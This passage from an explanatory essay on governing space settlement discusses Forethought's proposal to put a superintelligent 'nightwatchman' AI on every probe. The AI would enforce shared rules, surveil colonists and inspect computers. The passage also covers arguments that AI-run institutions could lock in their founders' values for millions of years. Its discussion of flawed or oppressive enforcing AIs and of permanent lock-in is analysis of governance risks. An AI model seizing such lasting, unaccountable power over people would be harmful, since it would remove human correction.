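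If somebody could cause such a disaster, a small risk in each territory would add up. Suppose people settle 10 billion star systems, and each system has a one in a billion chance of ever causing one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system does so is above 99.99%.

One reply to Stone argues that most of the listed disasters depend on doubtful physics or could be defended against. Self-replicating machines, for example, would meet resistance from other machines. Another reply suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could escape a disaster. That would give them a head start, but if space were not expanding, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch any slower probe. The expansion of space offers better protection, and the same reply estimates that in 100 to 150 billion years it will cut off the Local Group, the small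 cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, from the rest of the universe. Until then, the danger depends mainly on whether vacuum decay or something like it is possible.

If galaxies are easy to defend, it will be harder to stop an owner who fills one with suffering, because the defences that protect peaceful owners will also keep out anyone who tries to rescue the victims.

### Punishment that arrives too late

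Governments on Earth deter many crimes by punishing people afterwards. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that this will fail between galaxies. In its example, Earl on Earth agrees to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy in Andromeda agrees to run digital copies of Earl. A computer running copies of Earl may look much like any other computer from a distance. If Andy cheats, Earl could spend 2 million years making hedonium before he finds out.

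Whether cheating pays depends on how much Andy cares about the distant future. Suppose he gains d a year until Earl responds after L years, and then loses c a year for ever. If he discounts the future at a rate of r a year, his gains are worth d(1 − e^(−rL))/r today and his losses are worth c·e^(−rL)/r. Cheating therefore pays when

d(1 − e^(−rL)) > c·e^(−rL)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Andy loses 1 unit a year by running Earl's copies and gains 3 units a year from Earl's hedonium. If he cheats, he gains 1 unit a year for 2 million years. He then loses the hedonium but still avoids running the copies, so he is 2 units a year worse off than if he had kept the bargain. If his discount rate is one in a million a year, the left side is about 0.86 and the right side is about 0.27, so he does better to cheat. If it is one in ten million, the two sides are about 0.18 and 1.64, so he does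 better to keep the bargain.

Forethought is too quick to conclude that any system of distant punishment must fail. At the discount rates people use on Earth, often a few per cent a year, no penalty 2 million years away would matter. But someone who expected to live for billions of years might be far more patient.

But patience is not enough. A one in a million chance each year that Earl's successors will abandon the deal for their own reasons has the same effect on Andy as the higher discount rate. Someone must also be willing to carry out the punishment. If an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the war to somebody else. And no later penalty can undo vacuum decay or 2 million years of torture.

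### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes preventing such acts on the spot by requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from "nightwatchman state", another term for Nozick's minimal state. Forethought found the idea in a passing remark in the AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance.

The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony its probe founded. To stay ahead, it might have to monitor local industry and any new superintelligent AIs. It would stop colonists from launching probes without a nightwatchman on board, seizing other people's stars or breaking limits on wasteful racing. It would also stop them from endangering other territories or causing suffering on an enormous scale. Earl and Andy could ask the nightwatchmen in their two galaxies to check that both were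 keeping the bargain. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods, but colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

People would have to agree on the rules before any probes left, which could mean delaying settlement. Legitimate authorities could update the rules later. For example, if someone discovered a new way to destroy a galaxy, the authorities could tell every nightwatchman what to look for. But an update sent from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. If a new ban needed votes from both galaxies, people on Earth would wait at least 5 million years to learn how Andromeda had voted on their proposal.

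Forethought's first worry is that people will make permanent mistakes. If the rules cover too much and are hard to change, they could stop moral and social progress everywhere. If they cover too little, people will find ways around them, and if they are easy to change, someone with bad aims may rewrite them.

The second worry is that a single flaw could affect every territory. Suppose any nightwatchman design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every territory uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail together. If people use 100 independent designs, each in 1% of the territories, there is about a 63% chance that at least one fails, but the others will probably still work. Variety is safer if a faulty nightwatchman would oppress only the people in its own territory, but a single design is safer if one unguarded territory could destroy everything.

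The third worry is surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site and would need to inspect computers for suffering minds. For people who value privacy or self-government for its own sake, such monitoring would make even a peaceful future worse. Forethought proposes stricter checks for greater dangers, so that colonists might occasionally evade a tax but could never start vacuum decay unnoticed. Nobody can yet give strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole plan without such guarantees.

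Owners would also depend on the nightwatchmen to respect their titles, but people could at least choose and test these AIs before anyone left the solar system.

### Should the rules last for ever?

Even if the common rules hold, the values inside each territory may change. Daniel and his friends might leave a thousand stars wild, and a million years later their descendants might see no point in it.

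In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent this kind of drift. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store many copies of its founders' values, along with digital minds that understand those values. It could compare the copies to correct errors and restart one of the original minds whenever it needed to interpret an old rule. They think such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless a stronger power intervened.

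The arithmetic of copying supports part of this claim. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance of a mistake falls to about three in a million, and more copies would lower it further. This works only if errors occur independently, so it does not help when the founders were wrong or left something unclear. Restarting their minds might help with unclear rules, but the founders could disagree about a case that none of them had imagined.

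An institution like this could protect Daniel's stars long after his friends were gone, but it could just as easily preserve a cruel or dogmatic society. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show at most that such stability is technically possible, not that people would be wise to choose it.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect after another four. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Since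 digital minds might think much faster than people, Forethought adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

Expiry dates would be riskier for nightwatchmen. If their authority lapsed even briefly, colonists could launch probes that nobody could catch. A partition could let rules on taxes or contracts expire while keeping its bans on conquering or destroying other territories, but people would still have to decide in advance which rules were too important to lapse.

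Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. It thinks the vast majority of lives may come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But people living after the shutdown would have no nightwatchman to protect them from torture, and Forethought concedes that its plan would not prevent extreme suffering then.
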